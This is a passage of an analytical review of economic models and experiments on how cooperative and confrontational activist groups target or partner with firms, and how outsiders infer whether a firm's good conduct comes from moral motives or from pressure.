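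However, the reply supports attacking some company, and it isn't clear that it should be Birch. Amer and Bonardi counted an attack on any competitor, so their results don't show whether attacking a leader influences companies in the middle more than attacking a laggard would. They argue that it should, because the press is more likely to report an attack on a company with a good name, which is plausible but needs a direct comparison. If attacks on laggards worked nearly as well, activists could put pressure on the middle without giving the best companies a reason to stop improving. The top third's lack of response suggests that attacking leaders may discourage improvement, although some of those companies may have had little left to improve.

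In Baron's 2016 model, activists can't commit to leaving alone any company that meets a high standard, so even a conscientious firm is safe only when a campaign against it isn't worth running. Birch might do better with an activist that wants to work with it. *The Industrial Organization of Private Politics* (Baron 2012) models both activists that cooperate with firms and activists that confront them.

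## Which activists work with responsible firms and which confront the others

Suppose a second environmental group prefers helping paint makers to threatening them. Its chemists know which substitutes for the drying agent work, and customers trust its endorsement, but it has the staff for only one partner. The group that runs boycotts will leave that partner alone and target the other company. Birch and Cedar therefore each want to partner with the second group, both for its help and to avoid the boycott.

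Baron modelled this competition in his 2012 paper. The confrontational activist threatens harm, as before, while the cooperative one offers expertise or legitimacy. Its expertise can uncover benefits that a firm had missed, and its legitimacy is something the firm can't give itself. The more harmful the threatened campaign, the harder firms compete to work with the cooperative activist, so it benefits from the confrontational activist's threats.

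### Partners as shields

Many activist groups specialize in either cooperation or confrontation. In a 2014 survey of businesses that Baron and colleagues cite, the World Wildlife Fund and the Environmental Defense Fund were rated as trusted partners, while the Rainforest Action Network, which had campaigned against Citigroup, was in a category named "The Uninvited". Cooperative groups can also be selective. The World Wildlife Fund's Climate Savers program works with a single firm in an industry.

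Walmart began working with the Environmental Defense Fund in 2005, and two years later the group opened an office in Walmart's home town of Bentonville, Arkansas. Baron and colleagues think Walmart gained expertise, a better reputation and partial protection from confrontational environmentalists. The protection didn't extend to other issues, and union-backed activists kept campaigning against Walmart's treatment of unions.

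Field evidence indicates that partnering with an activist group can protect a firm from other activists. *Ripple effects* (Odziemkowska and McDonnell, 2024) studied 136 environmental organizations and 600 American firms, accounting for the fact that firms and groups choose each other. A firm faced fewer protests, boycotts and lawsuits from the rest of the movement when its partner was well connected, or was known for confrontation and for mobilizing the grassroots. A group with no history of confrontation may therefore protect a firm less.

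That finding makes the distinction between the two kinds of activist less clear, and some groups act as both. People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals (PETA) worked with McDonald's on animal welfare for nine years, then ended the truce in 2009 over how chickens should be slaughtered and launched a "McCruelty" campaign. The truce did not stop a more extreme group, the Animal Rights Militia, from attacking two McDonald's restaurants in California in 2004.

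### Who gets the partner

In Baron's 2012 model, if firms would refuse the confrontational activist's demands, the cooperative activist works with the socially responsible firm and the confrontational activist campaigns against a profit-maximizing one. If the threat of a campaign is strong enough that firms would give in, the cooperative activist has no preference about which firm to work with.

In the drying agent example, with invented numbers, replacing each 100 tonnes costs a firm $3 million, and Birch's managers value that improvement at $1 million. The confrontational group demands that a firm replace 500 tonnes and threatens a boycott that would do $6 million of harm. Accepting would cost Cedar $15 million and Birch $10 million, after subtracting the value its managers place on the improvement. Both amounts exceed $6 million, so both firms would rather face the boycott.

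To avoid the boycott, Cedar will promise the cooperative group up to 200 tonnes and Birch will promise up to 300. Each firm would concede up to the same amount under a direct $6 million threat. The group picks Birch, and the boycott targets Cedar.

Now raise the threat to $18 million, so that both companies would accept the demand. A company that fails to win the partnership will have to replace 500 tonnes anyway, so each will promise the cooperative group up to 500. Birch's moral concern makes no difference, since it applies equally to 500 tonnes replaced under threat and 500 replaced with a partner. The group has no reason to prefer either company. (The example ignores any income from the endorsement, which would break the tie in Birch's favour.)

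In the second case, the companies give in, so there is no boycott. Baron therefore predicts that whenever a campaign is visible, activists will be attacking a profit-maximizer and a responsible firm will have a partner. Someone who studied only visible campaigns could easily conclude that activists always sort firms this way, even in industries where the threat is so strong that activists don't.

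Baron stated the prediction more loosely in his Paris lecture. According to Bastianutti, he said that cooperative activists tend to align with firms with good CSP, while confrontational activists tend to target profit-maximizers.

### Why the earlier model pointed the other way

In Baron's 2009 model, the activist targets the morally managed firm because that firm yields more readily to pressure. In the 2012 model, the activist campaigns against the profit-maximizer instead. The moral firm can be equally responsive to pressure in both models, so the two results need not conflict.

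The main difference between the 2009 and 2012 models is probably the cooperative activist. In the 2009 model, all social pressure comes from threats, so an activist seeking the biggest concession has reason to threaten the softer firm. The 2012 model adds an activist that wants the softer firm as a partner, which leaves the other firm for the confrontational activist. In the paint example, without the chemists, a boycott group that could choose its demand would threaten Birch, the softer firm.

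The models also differ in what outsiders know and care about. The 2009 prediction depends on citizens ignoring firms' motives, whereas the 2012 prediction requires that the cooperative activist can recognize a responsible firm.

"Target" also has a slightly different meaning in the two predictions. An activist in the 2009 model may pressure a firm and settle with it, whereas the 2012 prediction is about observable campaigns. A moral firm that gave in quietly would support the 2009 prediction without contradicting the 2012 one.

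Both models could hold in the same industry. If five paint makers had managers like Birch's and the chemists could help only one, the other four would still be easy to pressure and would have no protection. In *Taking Aim*, McDonnell, Soule and King (2017) argue that activists are most likely to target the firms that were most receptive to past challenges and those that were most resistant. We would expect roughly this pattern if both models are partly right, though a firm can be receptive for commercial reasons.

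If the cooperative activist does make the difference, campaigns should shift from responsible firms to profit-maximizers as partnerships become more common. Baron's account of American environmentalism suggests that partnerships did spread. Environmental groups concentrated on government until the 1970s wave of regulation began to recede, and then many turned to campaigns against companies. On Baron's account, these campaigns created much of the demand for partnerships, because more firms began to regulate themselves to avoid being targeted, and some brought in activist groups to help.

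### Bidding for protection

Baron and colleagues simplified the 2012 model into a game that people could play online. Its two internet advertising firms are Adcom, which has a basic privacy policy and a mission that includes privacy, and Tracker, which has neither. PrivacyPlus is the cooperative activist, and Stryker is the confrontational one.

Once the firms know how much harm Stryker can do, each offers PrivacyPlus a stronger privacy policy. The strength of an offer is measured by the advertising revenue the firm would give up. PrivacyPlus chooses one firm, which carries out its offer and receives an endorsement worth r. Stryker then campaigns against the other firm, which gives up revenue equal to the threatened harm, h.

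If PrivacyPlus took the higher offer, both firms would bid r + h, which is $50 when the endorsement is worth $20 and the threat is $30. The winner would get $20 back from the endorsement and so lose $30, as much as the firm that Stryker attacked. Without threatening anyone, PrivacyPlus gets a stronger policy than Stryker does.

Baron and colleagues then allow for favouritism. PrivacyPlus treats Adcom's offer as if it were b dollars higher than it is. The firms don't know b, which may be negative, but they know that it is equally likely to fall anywhere between a lower limit L and an upper limit U. If Adcom offers xₐ and Tracker offers xₜ, PrivacyPlus chooses Adcom when xₐ + b is at least xₜ. The probability of this is

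(U − xₜ + xₐ)/(U − L)

A firm that adds a dollar to its offer is more likely to win, but pays a dollar more if it does. When both firms balance these effects, the equilibrium offers are

xₐ = r + (2hₐ + hₜ)/3 − (2U − L)/3

xₜ = r + (2hₜ + hₐ)/3 − (U − 2L)/3

where hₐ and hₜ are the threats to Adcom and Tracker. Each firm's offer rises with the threat to its rival as well as the threat to itself, because a frightened rival bids more. At these offers, PrivacyPlus chooses Adcom with probability

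(2U − L + hₐ − hₜ)/(3(U − L))

This is more than one-half if the average favouritism, B = (U + L)/2, is greater than hₜ − hₐ.

Baron and colleagues illustrate the formulas with a case in which Tracker offers $2 more than Adcom on average and PrivacyPlus still chooses Adcom 60 percent of the time. If the threats are equal, U is 8 and L is −2, so the average favouritism is $3. Adcom offers $6 less than in the simple auction, and Tracker offers $4 less.

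Adcom's expected profit exceeds Tracker's by

(hₜ − hₐ)/3 + 2B/3

which is $2 in this case. One of the paper's propositions says that Adcom earns more only if the threat to Tracker exceeds the threat to Adcom by at least 2B. That doesn't follow from the equation, and Adcom is ahead here even though the threats are equal.

With the endorsement at $20 and the threat to Tracker at $30, the formulas give these results:

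| Case | Adcom offers | Tracker offers | Chance that PrivacyPlus chooses Adcom | Adcom's profit advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal threats, no favouritism | $50 | $50 | 50% | $0 |
| Firms unsure which of them PrivacyPlus favours (b from −5 to 5) | $45 | $45 | 50% | $0 |
| PrivacyPlus tends to favour Adcom (b from −2 to 8) | $44 | $46 | 60% | $2 |
| Stryker also favours Adcom, threatening it with only $24 | $40 | $44 | 40% | $4 |

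Uncertainty lowers both offers by $5. Favouritism lowers Adcom's offer by another $1 and raises Tracker's by $1. When Stryker also favours Adcom, Tracker is more afraid of losing and outbids Adcom by more, so Adcom is less likely to get the partner. Adcom is still better off, because it faces a milder campaign if it loses.

### Paying for the other side's campaign

Sociologists call PrivacyPlus's gain from Stryker's threat a radical flank effect. A radical group can help moderates win larger concessions and make them look more attractive as partners. The office supplies chain Staples resumed buying from a paper company accused of deforestation in Indonesia after the company pledged to preserve forests. Staples also agreed to work with Greenpeace to monitor the pledge. The Rainforest Action Network criticized Staples and staged protests at its stores. Baron and colleagues argue that this pressure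 made Greenpeace a more appealing partner and gave it more bargaining power with Staples.

A cooperative activist that understands this has reason to help pay for the threat. Suppose the harm Stryker can do, in dollars, is ten times the square root of what it spends. Alone, Stryker spends $25 and threatens $50 of harm, because each further dollar would add less than a dollar of harm. If PrivacyPlus pays a third of the bill, Stryker spends about $56 and threatens $75. The offers to PrivacyPlus rise by $25, which is more than its share of the bill, about $19.

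If PrivacyPlus pays half, Stryker spends $100 and threatens $100 of harm. PrivacyPlus gets $50 more and pays $50, so it gains nothing for itself by contributing. But Stryker's target also gives up another $50. An activist that cares only about its own achievements should therefore pay a third, and one that cares about what the two activists achieve together should pay half. In Baron and colleagues' model, an activist with the joint aim always pays half. An activist with the narrower aim pays a share of α/(1 + α), where harm grows with spending to the power α.

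Activists need not pass money to each other directly, because a donor can fund both. In 2013 the Tides Foundation, which pools donations and makes grants, gave $97,000 to the Rainforest Action Network and more than $100,000 each to Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund. Baron and colleagues describe such donors as strategic. The grants fit that description, but the foundation could have made the same grants simply because it liked environmental groups.

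### What people did in the four roles

The theory doesn't determine whom, if anyone, activists favour. To find out, Baron and colleagues recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each participant played one of the four roles. Another group played Stryker and could set a different budget for each campaign. The researchers dropped people who failed comprehension checks or lowered their offers as the threat rose, which left 837 responses.

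Each firm could earn $100 in the game, but Adcom's basic policy had already cost it $10. The endorsement was worth $20. Stryker had $10 of its own to spend, and PrivacyPlus could add $0, $10 or $20, which made the harm $30, $45 or $52 respectively. The instructions mentioned Adcom's mission only once and didn't say that a stronger campaign would bring PrivacyPlus better offers.

Participants playing PrivacyPlus chose between computer-generated offers, drawn from the same distribution for both firms, rather than playing others live. Without favouritism, about half should have chosen Adcom, but 69 percent did. They were more likely to choose it if they expected a strong privacy policy from their partner. Baron and colleagues suggest that Adcom's mission and existing policy may have made it look "soft", and so more willing to go further. If so, part of the favouritism came from participants'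 guesses about the firm's type.

The participants who could set separate campaign budgets also went easier on Adcom:

| What the participant wanted to maximize | Average spending against Adcom | Average spending against Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Stryker's own achievements | $11.82 | $20.00 |
| Both activists' achievements | $12.84 | $21.37 |

About three-quarters of them gave the campaign against Tracker more than Stryker's own $10, which meant drawing on PrivacyPlus's money. Only about 30 percent did so for the campaign against Adcom.

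Participants were worse at seeing how the activists' work fitted together. Contributing $10 raised the harm by $15, so it was worthwhile even for a PrivacyPlus that cared only about its own results. The next $10 raised the harm by only $7, but both firms would then concede $7 more, so it was worthwhile for anyone who cared about the total. Yet 32 percent contributed nothing, half contributed $10 and 17 percent contributed $20. Of the 93 participants who said they cared about the total, only 23 gave the full $20, though the 93 gave $11.20 on average, compared with $4.70 among those who cared only about their own results.

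Among participants who played Stryker with a single budget, those who cared only about their own results asked PrivacyPlus for more money than those who cared about the total ($11.40 against $9.20). The theory predicts the opposite, with those who cared only about their own results asking for none.

Baron and colleagues simulated how participants' choices would combine by drawing one participant at random for each role, 120,000 times for each version of the game. When both firms faced the same threat, Adcom offered about $2 less than Tracker, but PrivacyPlus still chose Adcom 67 to 70 percent of the time. The average favouritism was between $2.94 and $3.62, close to the figure in the paper's illustration.

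When Stryker could set separate budgets of $10 or more, it threatened Adcom with about $36 on average and Tracker with about $44. PrivacyPlus chose Adcom a little less often, 62 or 63 percent of the time. When Stryker could also spend nothing, the average threat to Adcom fell to about $30, and PrivacyPlus chose Adcom only 51 to 56 percent of the time. This matches the last row of the table of offers, where a milder threat makes the favoured firm less likely to win a partner.

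Baron and colleagues suggest that self-regulation could be effective in winning favour before a campaign begins. Their profit equation can be used to estimate roughly what that favour is worth. With equal threats, Adcom's advantage is about $2, far less than the $10 it had paid for its basic policy. With separate budgets of at least $10, the advantage is about $8, and when Stryker can also spend nothing, it is about $13. The last figure is less certain because the firms never made offers for the case in which Stryker spent nothing, so the researchers had to estimate them. Both firms were also certain to face the activists. If the chance of that were only 50%, even the $13 advantage would be worth $6.50 in advance, and the policy wouldn't pay for itself through favouritism alone.

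### Whether favouritism explains the results

Both firms offered $8 to $14 less than the auction level. Baron and colleagues attribute this to uncertainty about favouritism, but they consider other explanations, including caution. A cautious firm might offer less because it would regret offering more than it needed to win, and losing would do it the same harm whatever it had offered. They argue that caution can't explain why Adcom offered less than Tracker, or why PrivacyPlus chose Adcom so often.

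The reply convincingly explains the difference between the firms' offers, but not why both were so low. If the threats were equal, the favouritism the researchers estimated from the players' choices would imply offers of about $57 from Adcom and $59 from Tracker, but the actual offers averaged about $49 and $51. Baron and colleagues suggest that the firms may also have expected Stryker to play favourites. But Tracker's offer should fall by only a third of any reduction in the threat to Adcom. For this to explain Tracker's gap of almost $9, people playing Tracker would have had to believe that Stryker's threat to Adcom was about $26 smaller than its threat to them. Caution seems a more likely explanation for most of the shortfall.

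What the firms' players believed gives mixed support. Those playing Adcom who expected preferential treatment did offer somewhat less, as the theory predicts. Those playing Tracker who expected worse treatment should have offered more, but they offered less too. Baron and colleagues think they were discouraged, since the effect was weaker among those who thought winning was important.

Another possibility is that each firm was unsure what its rival would offer. That would lower both offers, but there is no obvious reason for it to lower Adcom's more.

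The most serious alternative explanation is that PrivacyPlus's players gave Adcom credit for the privacy it already provided. The basic policy cost $10, so they would then have chosen Adcom whenever its offer was less than $10 below Tracker's, and Tracker otherwise. But 53 percent chose Adcom when its offer was up to $10 lower, and the same share chose it when the gap was larger. If this explanation were right, Adcom should also have offered between $6 and $7 less than Tracker, which is three times the actual gap.

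This rules out a precise $10 credit, but it doesn't rule out a looser preference for the company that seemed to care about privacy, which is close to what favouritism means. Accepting an offer $10 lower also cost PrivacyPlus's players only about 15 cents, because they received one real dollar for every $67 in the game. A real activist group that passed up a much stronger policy to work with a company it liked would have to explain that choice to its donors.

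Baron and colleagues add that a credit for past conduct shouldn't change how much Stryker spends, yet Stryker's players spent much less against Adcom. The prediction holds if players cared equally about every extra dollar's worth of privacy, as their instructions told them to. But they may have thought that Tracker's users, who had no protection, needed help more, and so campaigned harder against Tracker without feeling any goodwill towards Adcom. A version of the game in which, say, a court had ordered Adcom's policy would help to separate a preference for responsible firms from concern for unprotected users.

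### Where the moral manager would come in

No one in the experiment played a manager with moral motives. Adcom's policy was already paid for, so its players, like Tracker's, earned more by giving up less revenue. The experiment therefore measures how activists treat a firm with a responsible record, but it can't show how managers who care about privacy would bargain.

In the paint example, Birch won the partnership because it would promise more than Cedar, whereas Adcom won most often while offering less. The matching is the same in both cases, but the effects on the public are opposite. Partnerships produce better conduct when cooperative activists choose responsible firms because those firms will do more, but activists who choose them out of favouritism accept weaker promises. A morally managed firm that knew it was the favourite could use the advantage to save money, or it could carry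 on improving because its managers want to.

One field study suggests that cooperative groups have a practical reason to prefer firms with good records. In the Academy of Management's *Interview with Responsible Research Paper Award Winner*, Kate Odziemkowska describes the study, which covered 118 environmental organizations and 500 American firms over 25 years. She argues that working with a movement's adversary is risky for an activist group, so attacks on a firm should lead to a partnership only if the rest of the movement accepts such partnerships and the firm's reputation suggests that it will keep its promises. Baron and colleagues' game leaves out the risk of a broken promise, because the chosen firm always carries out its offer. If the game included that risk, a firm like Adcom could win with a lower offer because the activist would be more confident that the firm would keep its promise.

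Baron and colleagues describe their results as consistent with King and McDonnell, who found that a responsible image made companies more likely to be boycotted. It is hard to see how, since the responsible firm in the experiment was more likely to get a partner and faced a milder campaign if it didn't. The results may differ because Adcom had a policy as well as a mission, and nobody accused it of falling short of its image. Such accusations are part of King and McDonnell's explanation for the boycotts. The people playing PrivacyPlus and Stryker also read Adcom's mission in their instructions and had no reason to doubt it, whereas real activists have to decide whether to believe a company that claims such a mission.

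## What happens when outsiders cannot see the motive

A cooperative activist looking for a partner wants to know which paint makers have a conscience. So do customers, who expect a conscientious firm's good conduct to last. But a firm's type is private information, known to its managers but not to outsiders. Outsiders have to infer the motive from the firm's conduct, and managers who realize this may change that conduct to influence what outsiders conclude.

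### When conduct reveals the motive

Suppose half of all paint makers are like Birch, whose managers value removing all the solvent at $8 million a year, and half are like Cedar, whose managers care only about profit. Customers can see whether a firm's paint is clean. Together they will pay an extra $6 million a year to a firm they are sure is moral, an extra $3 million to one they think has an even chance of being moral, and nothing extra to one they are sure is self-interested. For now, no activist is threatening any firm.

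If removing the solvent costs $7 million, the moral firms remove it and the self-interested ones don't, because they could earn at most $6 million by imitating the moral firms. Economists call this a separating outcome. The types act differently, so customers can be sure that a firm selling clean paint is moral. If removal costs only $2 million, both types remove the solvent, which economists call a pooling outcome. Customers then learn nothing about a firm's motive from its clean paint. They still see an even chance that the firm is moral and pay $3 million, which is enough to make imitation worthwhile.

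Self-interested firms therefore stop imitating altogether once the cost reaches $6 million. Between $3 million and $6 million, some imitate and others don't. At a cost of $4 million, for example, imitation would be profitable if no self-interested firm did it, because clean paint would bring in $6 million. If they all imitated, clean paint would bring in $3 million and they would lose money. Imitating and not imitating are equally profitable when clean paint brings in exactly $4 million, which requires customers to be two-thirds sure that a firm selling it is moral.

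Bayes' rule, which updates a belief by comparing how likely each type was to do what the observer saw, gives the number of imitators. If a share q of self-interested firms imitate, the probability that a firm with clean paint is moral is

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5q)

This equals two-thirds when q is one-half. Out of 100 firms, 50 moral ones and 25 self-interested ones sell clean paint. The other 25 keep the solvent, which reveals that they are self-interested.

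| Cost of removal | Self-interested firms that imitate | Customers' belief that a clean firm is moral |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | All | 50% |
| $4 million | Half | 67% |
| $5 million | One in five | 83% |
| $7 million | None | 100% |

Birch's managers may pay up to $14 million for removal to prove what kind of firm they run, even though it is worth only $8 million to them otherwise. *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2006) shows how such proofs can become wasteful. Many charities now ask supporters to train for a marathon when they could just give money. In the model, a charity that wants everyone's support has no reason to demand such a sacrifice, but competing charities may demand it to attract the most devoted supporters. Competing ethical labels might similarly require firms to prove their commitment in ways that don't protect anyone.

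### How pressure muddies the signal

Now suppose removal costs $4 million and an environmental group threatens every firm that keeps the solvent with a boycott costing it $1 million. All the self-interested firms now remove the solvent, since the $3 million they gain from customers and the $1 million boycott loss they avoid cover the cost. Decorators benefit because 25 more firms have clean paint. But customers are only 50 percent sure that a clean firm is moral, so the campaign cuts Birch's extra revenue from $4 million to $3 million, even though Birch was already removing the solvent.

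Bénabou and Tirole model this problem for individuals. A good deed may come from any mix of conscience, material incentives and concern for reputation, and observers see only the deed. Larger material incentives make the deed weaker evidence of conscience, which psychologists call the overjustification effect. Kitzmueller applies the model to firms that receive subsidies for CSR. Such a company can lose customers who no longer believe that its good conduct reflects its culture.

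In the boycott example, pressure made conduct better overall, because the threat applied equally to both types. For pressure to make conduct worse, firms must also differ in how much a campaign would hurt them, and outsiders must be unable to see the difference. Adapted to a campaign, the model has each firm remove

x = (m + sh)/c + gρ

hundred tonnes of solvent, where

ρ = 1/(1 + θ²h²)

The harm the campaign does to a firm of average exposure for each 100 tonnes left in its paint is h. A firm's exposure is s, which is 1 on average and 0 for a firm that a boycott can't harm. Customers pay the firm g dollars for each dollar by which they raise their estimate of m. They attribute a share ρ of any difference in conduct to conscience, and this share falls as the threat grows. It falls faster when θ is large, meaning that exposure varies a lot between firms compared with moral concern.

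With m averaging $1 million, c at $1 million, and g and θ at 4 and 1, the formula gives these results:

| Threat per 100 tonnes | Share credited to conscience | Average firm removes (tonnes) | Moral, unexposed firm (m = 2, s = 0) | Self-interested, exposed firm (m = 0, s = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 500 | 600 | 400 |
| $1 million | 50% | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| $2 million | 20% | 380 | 280 | 480 |
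| $3 million | 10% | 440 | 240 | 640 |
| $4 million | 6% | 524 | 224 | 824 |

Without a threat, every firm, even one with no conscience, removes an extra 400 tonnes of solvent for the sake of its reputation. Customers expect this and subtract it, but a firm that left it out would look worse than it is. A boycott threat of $1 million makes removing solvent much less convincing as a sign of conscience, so firms cut what they remove for reputation by more than the threat adds. Any threat between about $0.3 million and $3.7 million leaves more solvent in the average firm's paint than no threat would. Above that range, the threat adds more removal than the weaker reputational motive takes away. Even then, a moral firm that a boycott can't hurt still removes less than it would without a threat, because it gets less credit for removing solvent and the threat gives it no reason to remove more.

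The danger is therefore greatest when firms care strongly about their reputations, the pressure is moderate, and nobody knows which firms were vulnerable to it. If every firm were equally exposed, customers could allow for the threat, and each extra $1 million of threat would simply remove another 100 tonnes. An activist that publicly names a single target should also do less damage to the credit other firms get for acting responsibly than one that threatens a whole industry.

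The effect of pressure also depends on whether firms are mainly seeking honour or avoiding shame. In another part of Bénabou and Tirole's model, forcing some people to do a good deed makes doing it less honourable but leaves refusing just as shameful. Pressure therefore works better for ordinary decency, such as not selling a known poison, because refusing marks a firm as one of a few bad ones. It works less well for exceptional generosity, such as paying the medical bills of every decorator in the country, because the few firms willing to do that have more honour to lose.

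An experiment by Mellström and Johannesson, which Bénabou and Tirole cite, shows that a material reward can discourage a good deed. They invited 238 people to join a blood-donor program. Among women, 52 percent agreed without payment, 30 percent when offered about $7, and 53 percent when they could pass the money to a cancer charity. Among men the figures were 28, 37 and 33 percent, and the payment's effect wasn't statistically significant. The model fits these results if women care more than men do about being seen, or seeing themselves, as caring. But offering an individual a small payment is very different from boycotting a company, so the experiment only indirectly supports the idea that campaigns backfire.

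More publicity gives firms more reason to behave well, but if some firms care much more about their image than others, it also makes observers suspect that good conduct is for show. In the model, once publicity is heavy, doubling the reputational incentive takes eight times as much publicity. This may be one reason some managers keep quiet about their good deeds. Lyon and Maxwell's *Greenwash* quotes a manager who told a researcher, "We don't want to go out thumping our chests", and preferred people to draw their own conclusions.

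### Reasons to disguise the type

A self-interested firm can gain customers by seeming moral, and in Baron and colleagues' experiment the firm with a mission was also more likely to win a partner. The easiest way to seem moral is to publish a mission statement. If this requires no sacrifice, every firm will do it and outsiders will learn nothing from the statements. Kitzmueller also thinks a firm's professed culture is an unreliable guide to its real one.

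The penalty for hypocrisy can make such statements more informative. Suppose a self-interested firm that professes a mission has a one-in-four chance of being exposed, which would cost it $16 million. Pretending then costs $4 million on average, the same as removing the solvent in the first example, so only half of the self-interested firms would risk it. Activists who expose false claims therefore help the firms whose claims are true, as long as they rarely accuse those firms by mistake.

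Birch, by contrast, may want to pass for a self-interested firm. A group that knows Birch has moral motives can use the $6 million threat over the drying agent to make it replace 100 tonnes more than Cedar. Those extra tonnes cost Birch $2 million, net of the moral value its managers see in them, so it would save that much by hiding its motives.

To keep passing as self-interested, Birch would have to stop voluntarily removing 100 tonnes of preservative, because a self-interested firm wouldn't do that. Its managers would give up a net benefit of $1 million, but the disguise is still worthwhile because it saves $2 million. Decorators would be worse off because the paint would contain 100 more tonnes of preservative and 100 more tonnes of the drying agent.

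The group may suspect that some firms that look like Cedar are really like Birch. But if it demands 300 tonnes from all of them, the real Cedars will refuse. Demanding 200 gets more on average unless at least two-thirds of these firms are secretly moral, in which case looking like Cedar no longer protects a moral firm from the higher demand. Moral firms therefore have a reason to hide their motive that is separate from Baron's 2009 condition, which concerns whether citizens distinguish moral from forced CSP.

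A firm may also want to look tough because giving in encourages further demands. Rice Business, describing research by Piazza and Perretti, warns companies that their decisions in one place may escalate activism elsewhere. It also tells activists that the companies most likely to give in are the most likely to help a movement grow.

Some companies understate their good conduct, which Kim and Lyon (2014) call "undue modesty" in *Greenwash vs. Brownwash*. According to the University of Michigan's *Brownwashing*, they found that utilities with low profits were more likely to play down their environmental progress in deregulated states, where market pressure was stronger. Growing companies and those that needed regulators to approve new projects were more likely to exaggerate it. According to Lyon, companies adjust what they say to whoever is watching them most closely. The utilities that played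 down their progress seem to have worried that investors might think the money wasted, so the study doesn't show that firms hide good conduct from activists.

Public universities in conservative American states faced political opposition when they extended benefits to employees' same-sex partners. Insight Into Academia's *Same Sex Benefits Can Survive Even in Red States* reports that the universities presented the policy as a way to compete for and keep staff, rather than leading with social justice. An outsider reading the announcements could not have told whether the universities' motive was practical, as they said, or moral, or some of each.

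### Whose concession persuades other firms

In *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, Briscoe and Safford (2008) followed the spread of partner benefits through the Fortune 500, a list of the largest American companies, from 1990 to 2005. They found that mainstream firms widely adopted the benefits after companies known for resisting activists had done so. The title refers to President Nixon's 1972 visit to China, an unexpected move for a Cold War president, after which other countries also opened relations with China.

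Bayes' rule helps explain why a resistant firm's example might be more persuasive than a receptive firm's. Suppose a mainstream company thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the benefits make business sense. A receptive firm would adopt them 90 percent of the time if they made business sense and, because it likes the cause, 80 percent of the time if they didn't. Seeing it adopt them raises the mainstream company's belief only to 53 percent. A resistant firm would adopt them 40 percent of the time if they made business sense and 5 percent of the time if they didn't, so seeing it adopt them raises the belief to 89 percent.

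In Briscoe and Safford's slightly different explanation, adoption by a resistant company signalled that the practice was no longer contentious and gave supporters inside other firms an argument for it. Groups of employees who wanted the benefits made adoption more likely at companies prone to activism, while at mainstream companies they made the firm more responsive to what others had already done. The two explanations are compatible, since a manager may want to know both whether a policy is profitable and whether it will cause controversy.

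If an activist wants a whole industry to change, a 200-tonne concession from Cedar may be worth more than a 300-tonne concession from Birch, because other firms can dismiss Birch's as a matter of conscience. But they can also dismiss Cedar's if they think Cedar had no choice.

In 2009, for example, United Students Against Sweatshops urged universities to stop buying from Russell Athletic, a clothing manufacturer that had closed a factory in Honduras after its 1,300 workers tried to unionize. *For activists disruption gains attention but education changes minds* (Briscoe, Gupta and Anner, 2016) reports that the students' first tactics, protests and sit-ins, won over a few of the targeted universities but didn't spread, because administrators elsewhere thought that universities shouldn't give in to intimidation. The students then brought workers from the closed factory to some campuses to describe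 how the company had treated them. This persuaded both targeted universities and ones the students had never targeted. More than 75 major universities eventually pledged to cut ties, and Russell gave in.

Briscoe and colleagues acknowledge that the protests, which came before the workers' tour, may have made it more effective. Still, the administrators reacted as the theory would predict. A university that gives in to a sit-in shows that it wanted the sit-in to end. If it instead changes its mind after hearing evidence, others have some reason to think the evidence is good. An activist who wants a concession to spread should therefore try to persuade a firm known to be hard to persuade.

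### What can reveal the type

Conduct that a firm expects nobody to see is good evidence of its motive. Switzerland's introduction of postal voting made it easier to vote, but neighbours could no longer see who had gone to the polls. Patricia Funk found that overall turnout didn't rise and that it fell in small communities, which suggests that some people had been voting to be seen. A surprise visit to a paint maker's foreign plant might provide similar evidence, but once the firm expects such visits, they become another form of pressure.

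Outsiders can also learn about a firm's motive from whether it looks for harm. Bénabou and Tirole describe an experiment by Dana and colleagues in which people could choose not to learn how their decisions affected others. Many who had seemed altruistic chose not to know and then acted selfishly. A company that advertises its concern for decorators but has never measured what they breathe may be doing the same.

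Conduct after the pressure ends is easier to observe. In Kitzmueller's two-period model, firms in the second period have no future customers to impress, so they no longer act for the sake of reputation. Subsidies still affect their conduct, so an observer has to allow for those.

Observers also need to look at where a company ends up after the pressure stops, as well as how far it retreats. If the $9 million threat over the preservative disappears and switching back costs nothing, Cedar and Birch both cut back by 300 tonnes, but Cedar goes back to 0 and Birch stops at 100. Someone who looked only at the size of the retreat would think them equally insincere. If each had built a new production line, both might stay where they were simply because the old line was gone. Either might also decide not to retreat because it expected the activists to return.

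A commitment that is hard to reverse can reveal sooner whether a firm is moral or self-interested. Suppose removing the solvent costs $4 million a year, and customers will pay $6 million this year to a firm they believe is moral. In each later year, there is only an even chance that they will pay it again. A self-interested firm that promises to keep the solvent out gains $2 million in the first year and loses an average of $1 million in each later year. It would sign a two-year commitment, break even on a three-year one and refuse anything longer. Birch's managers value clean paint at $8 million a year, so they would sign a commitment of any length.

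The test works only if the firm can't easily back out. A ten-year promise that the board can cancel next spring is effectively a one-year promise. The same applies to the commitments that some AI companies have written into their governance. Even a binding commitment may be better evidence of future conduct than of motive, since purely profit-seeking owners can also gain from one, as in Albuquerque and Cabral's model. That may be enough for customers who mainly want clean paint to stay clean. An activist deciding how much more to ask for would still want to know whether the managers would have done it anyway.

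## What field data say about motives and targeting

Like Birch's customers, researchers who study real companies have to infer a firm's motive. They can observe its ratings, its profits and the campaigns against it. Some look at how its conduct changes when profits or competition change, and others look for signs of what its managers value. Data on campaigns also show which firms activists target, though not always why.

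### Profit, conduct and pressure

Pressure may improve a firm's conduct, good conduct may attract pressure, and both may affect profit. A simple correlation can't separate these effects, so Baron, Harjoto and Jo jointly estimated three equations, for financial performance, CSP and social pressure, in which each outcome depends on the other two. This method needs something that changes one outcome without directly changing the others. For example, economists can use a frost in Brazil to estimate how coffee drinkers respond to higher prices, because the frost raises the price without changing anyone's taste for coffee. The estimate would be wrong if the frost also affected tastes.

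The data came from KLD, a research firm that listed each company's social and environmental "strengths" and "concerns". According to TIAS, Baron and his co-authors used the strengths to measure CSP and the concerns to measure social pressure. They measured financial performance by Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets.

They found that firms with better CSP or weaker finances faced more pressure, and that more pressure led to more CSP. We would expect this pattern if activists chose soft targets and those targets gave in. Stanford GSB reports that in a 2009 version of the study, which covered 2,010 companies, the effect of pressure came almost entirely from activists and other private groups rather than governments.

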